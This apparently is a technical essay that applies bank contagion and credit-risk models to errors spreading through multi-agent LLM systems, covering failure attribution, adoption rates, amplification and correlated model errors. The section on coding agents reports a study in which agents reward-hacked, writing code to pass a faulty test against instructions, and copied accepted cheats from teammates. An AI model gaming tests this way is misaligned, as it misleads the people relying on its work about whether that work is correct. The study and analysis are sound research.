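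Averaging *h* over quiet and bad runs before applying the formula overstates the probability of default. Attacks hit 3% of the simulated runs, so the overall probability is 0.97 × 4.7% + 0.03 × 91% = 7.3%. Putting the average *h* of 0.0093 into the formula gives 10.6%, because averaging spreads harmful actions evenly over all runs when many of them occur in the few attacked runs. The formula also treats one harmful action and five as the same event, although an agent under attack would take an average of 12 × 0.18 = 2.2 harmful actions per run.

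*h* depends on what counts as a step. If researchers log every step as two, *T* doubles to 24 and the matching *h* falls to about 0.002. Two published rates are comparable only if the researchers divided the work the same way.

### Checking the model that scores errors

Estimating *h* for wrong outputs requires deciding which outputs are wrong. Researchers often give this job to another AI model, whose mistakes then affect the estimate. Suppose 0.4% of outputs are wrong, and the scoring model flags 80% of them but also 1% of the correct ones. The measured error rate will be 1.3%, over three times the true rate, and about three-quarters of the flagged outputs will be correct.

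Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, checked the scoring model used with REPA, their system for predicting how errors spread through a network. REPA learns from pairs of runs on the same question, one normal and one with an error injected. The scoring model grades outputs for factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task. To check it, they had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 grade 200 pairs, each with two different prompts, and used the average grade as the reference.

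Yu, Lu and colleagues measured agreement with Lin's concordance coefficient, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls when one scorer consistently gives higher or lower scores than the other. A scorer that always reported half the reference value would have a perfect correlation but a concordance of at most 0.8. The scoring model they chose, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, reached 0.87 for changes in factual error and 0.60 for changes in hallucination. The two reference models agreed with each other at 0.93 and 0.75, so hallucination was harder for them to score as well.

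The check uses two other AI models as its reference, so a mistake that all three share would look like agreement. It also doesn't cover REPA's main predictions about how errors spread. Those rely on scores from an earlier protocol, which Yu, Lu and colleagues say the new check does not validate.

Other researchers use a model to classify failures by type. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, has 14 types in three groups: flaws in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), an AI annotator matched expert labels 94% of the time in MAST's original validation, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). *Ask Your Advisor* used an AI judge to apply the same taxonomy, and a manual check of 40 runs confirmed the judge's main label in 87.5% of them.

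Results are worse for finer labels. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gave models whole records of debates between agents. The models could sometimes identify broad categories of failure, but they struggled to tie a failure to a particular turn or to tell whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

### Naming the agent and the step

The input to a contagion model must also specify which agent failed, because each exposure is between two particular agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a test of identifying the responsible agent, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. In the test, a mistake is *decisive* if correcting it and letting the later steps adjust would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one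 counts as the cause of the failure.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule for their test, TraceElephant. They blame the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, that agent is at fault.

The misread invoice counts as the reading agent's failure under Who&When's rule, but as the approving agent's under TraceElephant's if catching such errors was that agent's job. Whether it was is debatable, because the purchase order left the price open. Over a year, the choice of rule could move most of the recorded failures from one agent to the other without any change in what either did.

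In 2025, the best results on Who&When were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them in October 2026, including Anthropic's Opus 5, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
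| Who&When, shorter logs (about 9 steps), Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, longer logs (about 29 steps), Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

GPT-5.6 Terra beat Opus 5 at naming the right step in the shorter logs, with 52.4%, and Opus 4.8 beat it in the longer ones, with 39.3%. The scores for the longer logs are all multiples of 1/28, so a single log moves them by 3.6 points and small differences mean little. In August 2026, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* reported 72.3% accuracy in naming the agent and 50.0% in naming the step, using a method that first filters out irrelevant parts of the record.

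Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer agents to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) counts an average of 5.7 agents per run in the longer logs. GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of those logs but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often identified the agent without finding its mistake. Step scores can also mislead, because if decisive mistakes tend to come early, a program that always names an early step will score well without reading the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports only the gain over a guess based on position.

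Hiding the agents' inputs and the system description cuts step accuracy on TraceElephant from 30% to 17%. Chen and colleagues also judged that, in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer who saw only the outputs could not reliably say what went wrong. When the method could rerun the system from a suspected step and see what changed, average step accuracy rose to 33.3%.

People also find the task hard. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs, and their opinions differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another thinks either order is fine. The paper concludes that AI models' low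 scores come largely from tests that accept only one answer.

That explanation probably accounts for some of the low scores, but not all. In TraceElephant, the experts' first-round labels for the step at fault had a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.64, well below perfect agreement but far above chance. AI judges also disagree with each other. For *ReCast* (2026), three models from different companies each named the step at fault in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs and two of the three agreed on 346. People had to review the remaining 384.

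Sometimes no agent is to blame for a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a broken dependency or a wrong permission can make a correct action look faulty. It recommends rerunning the same agent with one part of its environment changed, to see whether the failure recurs. If the evidence still fits several causes, the verdict should be "unresolved". Bank records have no such category for a missed payment, and if a model allows only "failed" or "not failed", whoever labels the cases would have to guess at the unresolved ones.

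### Partial and temporary failure

An agent often fails at something and then corrects it. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, annotators did not mark an agent's first failed attempt as an error because they regarded it as legitimate exploration. Banks similarly do not count a borrower as in default for being ten days late. But the number of retries allowed before an agent counts as having failed affects *h*, and there is no agreed number comparable to the banks' 90 days.

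Partial failure is harder to classify. If an agent misreads one invoice in a thousand and a single misreading counts as default, it defaults in 63% of months when it handles 1,000 invoices a month, and in 99% when it handles 5,000. The manufacturer learns little about the agent from either figure, because its error rate is 0.1% in both cases.

A state between 0 and 1 avoids this problem, but the number could mean at least three things. It could be the share of outputs that are wrong, such as 0.001 for this agent. It could be how bad one output is, which REPA's scoring model grades. Or it could be the share of reviewers who think a step was faulty, called the consensus rate, which In and colleagues use to rank steps for repair. A step that two of three experts marked as faulty has a consensus rate of 0.67, however serious the fault is.

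Severity looks most like the state in DebtRank, where lenders write down loans in proportion to the borrower's loss. That rule would carry over to agents only if slightly wrong outputs did slight damage. But 12,000 differs from 1,200.00 by only a few characters, and the mistake cost 10,800. If the agent had returned a recipe instead of an amount, the output would have been entirely wrong but probably harmless, because the next agent could not have paid it. Yu, Lu and colleagues describe their scores as responses to injected errors, not as probabilities that a task fails.

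A yes-or-no state still works well for halts and breaches of authority, where a clock or a written permission is enough to tell whether the agent failed. For wrong outputs, the share of outputs that are wrong is probably a better measure. Multiplying it by the number of invoices gives the expected number of errors, and it doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer counts by the week or by the month. Each kind of error needs its own share, since otherwise a misspelt street name would count the same as a misplaced decimal point.

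## Transmission: how errors are copied, amplified and corrected

### Dividing a loss, copying an error

Errors can multiply as they spread among agents, whereas a bank's shortfall is divided among its creditors. If a bank falls $1 short on its debts to three creditors, they lose $1 between them, and whatever one avoids falls on the other two. But if three agents read another agent's wrong output and each has a 50% chance of relying on the error, they produce 1.5 new errors on average, and the original remains. One reader's mistake doesn't protect the others, because reading an output doesn't use it up. If each wrong output again has three new readers, the next step adds 2.25 errors on average, and the one after that 3.4.

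In matrix terms, clearing relies on the shares *s*ⱼᵢ, the fraction of bank *j*'s debt that it owes to bank *i*. However many creditors a bank has,

Σᵢ *s*ⱼᵢ ≤ 1

In the three-bank example, A's shares were 0.6 and 0.4. The corresponding number for agents is the *adoption probability* *w*ⱼᵢ, the chance that agent *i* relies on an error in agent *j*'s output. Only the number of readers limits the sum of these probabilities over *j*'s readers. The sum is 1.5 for the three readers above, and would be 50 for 100 readers with the same average probability. It is also the average number of new errors that one error produces in one step. Errors tend to die out if the sum is below 1 for every agent, and to spread until no agents are left to reach if it is above 1 for every agent.

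DebtRank has no such limit either, since the ratio of a loan to the lender's net worth can exceed 1. In this respect, errors spread among agents more like losses in DebtRank than like losses in clearing. But DebtRank's ratios come from balance sheets, while the probability that an agent adopts an error has to be measured in experiments.

Adoption probabilities can be used to count wrong outputs, but the loss from each one has to be measured separately. The misread invoice led to a wrong payment and a wrong forecast, but the $10,800 loss came only from the payment. If the first agent had instead saved a wrong account number in the supplier database, and three later payments of $10,800 each had used it, the manufacturer would have sent $32,400 to the wrong account.

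### A model with adoption and decay

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tracks a single false claim through a group of agents that exchange messages in rounds. An agent has adopted the claim if its output asserts the claim or reaches a conclusion that depends on it. For example, if a 1,200 invoice is misread as 12,000, a checking agent that writes "12,000 looks like a misreading of 1,200" has mentioned the error but not adopted it. An agent that includes the 12,000 in the total of its cash forecast has adopted the error, even if the forecast never mentions the invoice.

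Write *x*ᵢ(*t*) for the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*. The model updates it as follows:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *x*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *x*ᵢ(*t*)) × [ 1 − Πⱼ (1 − β *a*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)) ]

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output and 0 if it doesn't. β is the adoption probability for one reading of one affected output, and is the same for every link. The *decay rate* δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking an outside source. The first term covers agents that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it.

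The product is the chance that no output an agent reads leads it to adopt the claim. With β = 0.5, an agent that reads three affected outputs adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. Each extra affected output raises this probability by less than the one before, because an agent can adopt the claim only once. Extra readers don't reduce each other's chance of adopting the claim, so one error can still produce 1.5 new ones on average.

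While few agents hold the claim, the equation is close to a linear one:

*x*(*t*+1) ≈ [ (1 − δ) *I* + β*A* ] *x*(*t*)

where *A* is the matrix of the *a*ᵢⱼ and *I* is the identity matrix. The largest eigenvalue of the bracket is 1 − δ + βρ(*A*), where ρ(*A*) is the spectral radius of *A*, the size of its largest eigenvalue. It exceeds 1 when

βρ(*A*) > δ

This is Xie and colleagues' criterion for early amplification. It plays the same role as the eigenvalue test in DebtRank.

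To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in a group of five agents and counted how many agents' outputs contained it after each of five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each of four networks and chose the β and δ that best matched the average. Each network's connections determine its spectral radius, shown below.

| Network | β | δ | ρ(*A*) | βρ(*A*) | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
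| Hub with four workers, two-way links | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some links made two-way at random | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.73 | 0 to 1.47 | 82% |

The model's curves fit the data closely, but a codeword, unlike a false claim, has no meaning, so an agent has no reason to doubt it and nothing to check it against. The fitted β is therefore closer to the chance that an agent copies text than to the chance that it believes something false. The codeword's lack of meaning probably also explains why δ is so close to zero. With δ at 0.025 or less, almost any network with a two-way link meets the criterion, since two agents that read each other already form a network with a spectral radius of 1, so the criterion does little to separate risky networks from safe ones.

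β falls from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 in the network where every agent reads every other, so it does not depend on the agents alone. An agent with four messages to read may copy less from each, or the four readings may not be independent, although the formula assumes they are. Either way, a β measured in one network can't simply be applied to another.

### Why the criterion fails on a one-way chain

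In a one-way chain, no path leads back to an agent that has already sent its message, so the network's spectral radius is zero. Zero is never greater than δ, so the criterion predicts no amplification, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain.

The eigenvalue describes the long run, but the experiment lasted five rounds. Nobody passes the codeword back to the first agent, so once that agent drops it, that agent cannot get it back, and the same then happens further along the chain. With δ = 0.005 this is slow, and the first agent still has an even chance of holding the codeword after almost 140 rounds. Meanwhile, the codeword spreads down the chain. If only the first agent holds it at the start, the update equation with the fitted values gives a share of holders that rises from 20% to 38%, 57%, 75% and 93%. The equation therefore handles the chain well, even though the eigenvalue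 shortcut derived from it fails.

(The fitted β for the chain is a little doubtful for another reason. Xie and colleagues started the fitted model with all five agents at the same average level of adoption, although they had planted the codeword in one place. In a chain, it matters a great deal whether the codeword starts at the front or is spread evenly.)

The payment department is also a one-way chain, as are many business workflows. A misread invoice can reach the forecast in three steps, whatever the spectral radius. The spectral radius criterion works better for groups that keep reading each other's messages for many rounds, such as agents in a long debate.

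The criterion also doesn't depend on where an error starts. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source, either in the agent that coordinates a team or in one of its workers. With the software framework LangGraph, the infection rate was 100% when the notice started with the coordinator and 9.7% when it started with a worker. With another framework, CrewAI, the rates were 100% and 15.9%. The links between agents were the same wherever the notice started, so ρ(*A*) was too. The linear model accounts for position through the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue, but for a hub with three workers it gives the hub only 1.7 times a worker's influence. The measured infection rates differed by factors of 10.3 and 6.3. Perhaps coordinators ignored most of what a worker told them while workers followed the coordinator, which a model with the same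 β for every link cannot represent.

Xie and colleagues themselves call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. It helps explain why loops are dangerous, but a supervisor who relied on it would approve every one-way workflow.

### Adding up the paths

REPA, the prediction system mentioned earlier, avoids the problem by adding up a finite number of paths instead of calculating long-run behavior. Yu, Lu and colleagues pair each normal run with one that has a planted error, then score how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, from 0 to 1 for each of the four types of error.

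They then fit two matrices for each agent. The *input matrix* describes how differences in the outputs an agent reads, and any planted error, combine into a difference in its input. The *response matrix* describes how that difference changes its output. Fitting the two separately distinguishes an agent that received a bad message from one that handled a message badly. The matrices can also represent one type of error turning into another, as when a factual error upstream leads to an irrelevant answer downstream.

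With a single type of error, the matrices are just numbers. Suppose a planted error changes the first agent's input by 0.5 and its response is 0.8, so its output changes by 0.4. Two agents read that output, and for each of them the input and response numbers multiply to 0.6, so their outputs change by 0.24. A fourth agent reads both, with a combined weight of 0.7 for each. The change in its output is

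0.24 × 0.7 + 0.24 × 0.7 = 0.336

Each path from the planted error to the final output contributes the product of the fitted numbers along it, and the prediction is the sum of these products. Yu, Lu and colleagues require only that the numbers not be negative, so the contributions can add up to more than the original change.

For a whole workflow, put the combined weights into a matrix *W*. The total effect of a change is then

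*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ

where *L* is the number of links in the longest path. In a one-way workflow, every higher power of *W* is zero, so the sum stops by itself and no eigenvalue needs to be below 1. REPA deals with loops by treating each call to an agent as a separate point in the network. Two agents that each speak three times become six points, and messages run only forward in time.

Yu, Lu and colleagues fitted the matrices on one set of questions and tested them on others, using three Qwen language models and six workflows, including a chain, a debate and a vote. In each test, REPA was given only the size of the planted error and the structure of the workflow, and predicted how much the final output would change. The comparison method, direct regression, related the planted error to the final change without using the workflow.

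REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for direct regression. A rank correlation is 1 when the predictions put all cases in the right order and 0 when the order is no better than chance. REPA's correlation was similar for all three models (0.84, 0.85 and 0.83). These results are good evidence that measurements of single agents can show which arrangements are more vulnerable.

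Rank correlation doesn't measure how close the predicted amounts are, though. If a method predicts losses of $1, $2 and $3 for three workflows and the actual losses are $10, $2,000 and $1 million, the rank correlation is still a perfect 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, REPA's predictions were off by about 0.23 on average and those of direct regression by about 0.25, so using the workflow improved the ranking a great deal but reduced the average error by only about 9%. The ranking may have improved more partly because it compares averages over many questions, where random differences between single answers cancel out.

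A wider test on ten sets of questions gave similar results. Rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and average errors ranged from 0.02 to 0.49 (nearly half the scale). A company could use REPA to decide which workflow to check first, but not how much money to set aside. The scores measure changes in text, so even a perfect prediction would still have to be converted into an estimate of loss.

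### Three amplification factors

Several papers report an *amplification factor*. The published values range from 0.64 to 17.2, mainly because the papers measure different things.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with the same computing budget for each. In "independent" teams, agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In "centralized" teams, a coordinator checks the answers before the system joins them. Errors were amplified by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in teams whose agents debate as equals, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 in centralized teams.

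Kim and colleagues report a factor of 17.2 for independent teams, which they define as the extra computing work that results from coordination failures and estimate from the length of the agents' records. Elsewhere they describe the same figure as errors spreading to 17.2 times the baseline, which could be misread to mean that independent teams make 17 times as many errors. That is impossible, because single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as many. The definition is also hard to reconcile with their finding that independent teams had no coordination failures, since those agents don't coordinate. Once they controlled for other features of the teams, the factor did not significantly predict success.

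The paper also defines a second factor, the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3. This factor measures amplification in the ordinary sense. The paper's average success rates imply slightly lower values, about 1.18 for independent teams and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other three. On average, then, passing work between agents did not multiply failures or prevent many of them, although results varied widely by task. Centralized teams did much better than single agents at financial analysis and much worse at planning in a game.

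*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a limit for this second kind of ratio. Suppose *n* agents each do one part of a job, each fails with probability *p*, and the whole job fails if any part does. If the failures are independent, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most *np*, so the job's failure rate is at most *n* times a single agent's. The paper cites the 17.2 and 4.4 next to this result. Kim and colleagues' main analysis used at most four agents, so the limit would be 4. Both figures exceed it, which is another sign that they are not ratios of failure rates.

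In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors shrank as agents built on earlier answers. They asked questions on ten subjects, such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and had two or three agents answer in turn, each reading the question and all earlier answers. They split every answer into single claims and scored each claim using reference facts and an AI judge, with higher scores for weaker support. The amplification factor, which is the last agent's average score divided by the first agent's, was 0.84 for two agents and 0.64 for three.

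Some of this improvement is due to the choice of models. We can tell from the average scores that GPT-5.3 always answered first and LLaMA-3-70B always third, because LLaMA's overall average matches the final score of the three-agent chains to six decimal places. A better model at the end would lower the score even if no agent corrected anything. A further test used all six orders of the three models. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first and about 0.33 when it answered last, so reading earlier answers does seem to help. Ending with LLaMA instead lowered the score further, to about 0.27.

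Corrections also removed some accurate material. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three-agent chains. Of the claims that Jamshidi and colleagues tracked from one agent to the next, 35% were corrected, 19% became less wrong, 21% stayed as wrong as before, 7% became worse and 11% disappeared. About 4% were correct claims that the next agent got wrong or dropped.

These shares give a rough probability that an agent adopts an error it has a chance to notice. The probability is about 0.29 if only claims that stayed as wrong or became worse count as errors, and 0.48 if partly corrected claims count too. In a chain with one reader per answer, errors die out at either value. With three readers per answer, each error leads to 0.86 new ones at the lower value and 1.44 at the higher, so whether errors would grow depends on how wrong a claim must be to count. Evidence that errors die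 out in a chain therefore doesn't show that they would die out in a network with more readers per answer.

### How cheating spreads among coding agents

The most detailed measurements of adoption come from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code specifically to pass that test, which the instructions forbade.

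When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted each submission. If the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Every agent that cheated wrote its own code rather than pasting a teammate's.

Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, which allows a test of the product formula in Xie and colleagues' model. The last column gives the formula's prediction if each cheat has its own independent chance of leading to adoption.

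| Model | No cheat in the record | One | Three | Three, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | over 99% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | over 99% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

For gpt-5.6-terra, seeing one cheat cut the share of agents that stayed honest from 83% to 42%. If each further cheat had the same effect, three would have cut it to about 11%, but 32% stayed honest. Each figure comes from 78 agents, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. It looks as though some agents cheat after one example and others don't cheat however many they see. This would help explain why the fitted β was so low in the network where everyone reads everyone. In a dense network, the product formula may exaggerate how much repeated exposure matters.

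The adoption probability also depends on what is recorded about an error. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but 68% did so when the record also showed that an audit had later overturned the approval. In another, an AI reviewer read all the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated, presumably because the rejected code showed them how to pass. A company has the same problem if it marks a wrong output as rejected but leaves it where other agents can read it.

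Results vary even more between models than between labels. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of the models may depend on the setting.

To study spread over longer distances, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

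The planted cheater can't have started most of the early cheating, because it had only six neighbours and about 21 of the other 191 agents in each network (11%) cheated early. Vaid found one possible source in a separate experiment, in which 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. Xie and colleagues' equation has no term for errors that arise on their own, so fitting it to a network like this would attribute those errors to copying and overestimate β.

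The same networks then worked on a second problem, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The probability of adoption therefore depends on the task as well as on the model and the network. This is a serious difficulty for contagion models like those used for banks, where one bank's debt to another doesn't change with the type of shock.

In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a new problem with an empty record. When they continued the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Replacing the agent removed most of the effect, which means a high δ in Xie and colleagues' terms.

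Corrections spread through the same channels as errors. In a team with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after a warning from one honest agent, and 2 did after a second warning. In the large networks, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In one comparison, 82% of agents cheated after a warning about an accepted cheat, and 20% did after the same warning about an unlabelled one. A model with a constant δ does not capture this, because the chance of correction depends on who has spoken and what the system has already approved.

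None of these figures applies directly to the misread invoice. A cheat helps an agent pass a test, and the agent knows the rule, whereas nobody gains from a misplaced decimal point and the next agent may be unable to notice it. The experiments do show that adoption of the same error can range from 0% to nearly 100%, so a contagion model that assumes a single value would be close to guesswork.

### What is lost without conservation

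Conservation provides an accounting check in a bank model. In the three-bank example, a total of 33 instead of 30 would have shown that someone had counted a loss twice. Conservation also limits the total loss to the size of the original shock, unless default itself costs money.

For agents, the closest thing to the accounting check is a count:

wrong outputs now = wrong outputs before − corrected + copied + newly made

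A company can fill this in if its records show which outputs each agent used. But the count balances even if half of the errors go unnoticed, because an unnoticed error is missing from both sides. The bank check is stronger because it compares two figures from different sources, the fall in A's assets and the losses of B and C.

Planting known errors can help estimate how many real errors there are, including those that checks miss. Xie and colleagues knew where their codeword started, so they knew the origin of every copy they found. If a company plants 50 harmless test errors and its checks find 40 of them, along with 20 real errors, there are probably around 25 real errors in total. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful for mistakes that look plausible.

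There are several substitutes for the ceiling, and each limits something different. If every error produces *R* new ones on average and *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

With three readers and an adoption probability of 0.2, *R* is 0.6 and the total is 2.5 wrong outputs. With an adoption probability of 0.3, *R* is 0.9 and the total is 10, so a small error in measuring adoption greatly changes the estimated total. In a one-way workflow, the sum stops after the last step, so it is finite even when *R* is above 1. Three steps with *R* = 1.5 give about 8.1 wrong outputs. These are averages, and a single case can be worse.

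The limit from *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* applies to the chance that at least one of *n* parts fails. It is more robust than the theorem suggests, because this chance is never more than the sum of the parts' separate chances of failure, even if the failures are not independent. But the limit covers only how often something goes wrong, with ten simultaneous failures counted the same as one.

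A true maximum can be calculated without an adoption probability, by assuming that every agent downstream of an error relies on it and adding up the largest loss each could then cause. In the payment department, a misread invoice can reach three later outputs, only one of which moves money. With the $5,000 limit on unapproved payments suggested earlier, the direct loss from one misread invoice can't exceed $5,000, provided the agent pays each invoice only once. This maximum is usually far above the likely loss, and it can be calculated only where somebody has set and enforced a limit on each action. Still, it is the only one of these substitutes that limits a loss rather than a number of errors or a probability.

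Once an error has moved money, conservation applies again. If the manufacturer overpays a supplier by $10,800, the supplier has that money, and whatever it returns reduces the manufacturer's loss by the same amount. An insurer's payment also moves part of the loss without adding to it. A clearing model could therefore divide the cost of the wrong payments among the companies involved, but another model would be needed to estimate how many wrong payments there were.

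## Common exposure: agents that share a model or provider

Many agents can fail at once without passing any error to each other. The manufacturer's four agents all run on the same hosted model. Suppose the provider updates that model, and the new version reads the German amount 1.200,00 as 1.20. The reading agent then misreads invoices that write amounts this way, and if the approving agent rereads them as a check, it makes the same mistake. So do agents at other companies that use the model, even if they have never exchanged a message with the manufacturer's agents.

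Agents have a *common exposure* when many of them depend on the same model, provider or data, so that one fault reaches all of them at once. A list of links between agents leaves this exposure out, because agents at different companies can share a provider without being linked to each other.

Banks have the same problem when they hold the same asset. Suppose B and C have lent each other nothing, but each owns 50 worth of the same bond. If the bond loses 20% of its value, each bank loses 10, although a table of interbank loans would show zero exposure between them. If B then has to sell its bonds and the sale pushes the price down further, C loses again. Stress testers can calculate the first loss from the banks' accounts by multiplying the value of each holding by the percentage fall in price.

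An agent's exposure to a model outage can be measured by the share of its work that needs the model, much as an investor's exposure to a bond is measured by the size of the holding. Exposure to wrong outputs is harder to measure. When a bond's price falls, every owner loses the same percentage, but a faulty model update might hurt only companies that receive German invoices. Adding the shared model to the network as its own node solves part of the problem, but different models can also make the same mistake, and then there is no shared node to add.

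### The single-factor model

Credit analysts usually represent common exposure with a *single-factor model*. Each borrower has a hidden score with two parts, one that all borrowers share and one of its own, and it defaults if the score falls below a threshold. Nagaraj and Lee use the same device for agents. In their simulation, agent *i* comes under attack when

√*r* × *F* + √(1 − *r*) × *ε*ᵢ < Φ⁻¹(*π*)

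*F* is the common factor and *ε*ᵢ is the part specific to agent *i*, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). *π* is the average probability of an attack, and Φ⁻¹(*π*) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability *π*. The correlation *r* sets how much the common factor matters. When *r* is 0, the agents are independent, and when it is 1, either all of them come under attack or none do.

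Once *F* is fixed, only the agents' own parts still vary, so in a large fleet the share under attack is

Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*π*) − √*r* × *F*) / √(1 − *r*) )

Nagaraj and Lee set *π* to 3% and *r* to 0.55. The share of agents under attack is then 0.25% when *F* is at its average of 0, 28% when *F* is −2, and 70% when *F* is −3. *F* falls below −2 about once in 44 draws, so the 3% average combines many quiet periods with a few very bad ones. The Basel formula for loans to companies uses lower values of *r*, between 0.12 and 0.24.

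Nagaraj and Lee then calculate how much money per agent would cover the losses in 99% of cases. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, losses largely average out, and each agent needs only $153. If all 256 agents share one model, each needs $782, roughly five times as much. The parameters are illustrative, so the factor of five is not an estimate for any real fleet. Their claim that a fleet on one model earns no credit for diversification is too strong, because pooling still reduces the amount per agent by 65% from the single-agent figure before the benefit levels off.

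### Why more policies don't remove the risk

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, reach a similar result for an insurer that covers many agents. With probability *q*, a common fault such as a bad model update occurs, and every policy suffers a systemic loss. Otherwise every policy has its ordinary loss. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

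*q*(1 − *q*) × (average systemic loss − average ordinary loss)²

The number of policies does not appear in this formula because, with enough policies, individual luck averages out and the average loss can take only two values, one for years with a common fault and one for years without. The formula is the variance of that average loss.

Suppose a common fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year, and that the average loss per policy is $100,000 if it does and $100 if it doesn't. Then

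mean = 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,099

standard deviation = √(0.01 × 0.99) × $99,900 ≈ $9,940

With 10,000 policies priced at the mean, the insurer collects $11 million a year. It pays out $1 million in an ordinary year and $1 billion in a year with a common fault. If each policy instead had its own independent 1% chance of the large loss, the mean would be the same, but the standard deviation of the average loss per policy would be only $99. It would fall further as the insurer sold more policies.

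A standard deviation of $9,940 describes these losses poorly, because no year's loss is close to the mean. Nagaraj and Lee use *expected shortfall*, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases, and prove that a common shock sets a lower bound on it too. In the example, one in five of the worst 5% of years has a common fault, so the average loss in those worst years is 0.2 × $100,000 + 0.8 × $100 = $20,080 per policy, however many policies there are.

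### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying from several providers reduces this risk only if their models fail on different inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A customer who bought both models would have had almost no protection against shared mistakes.

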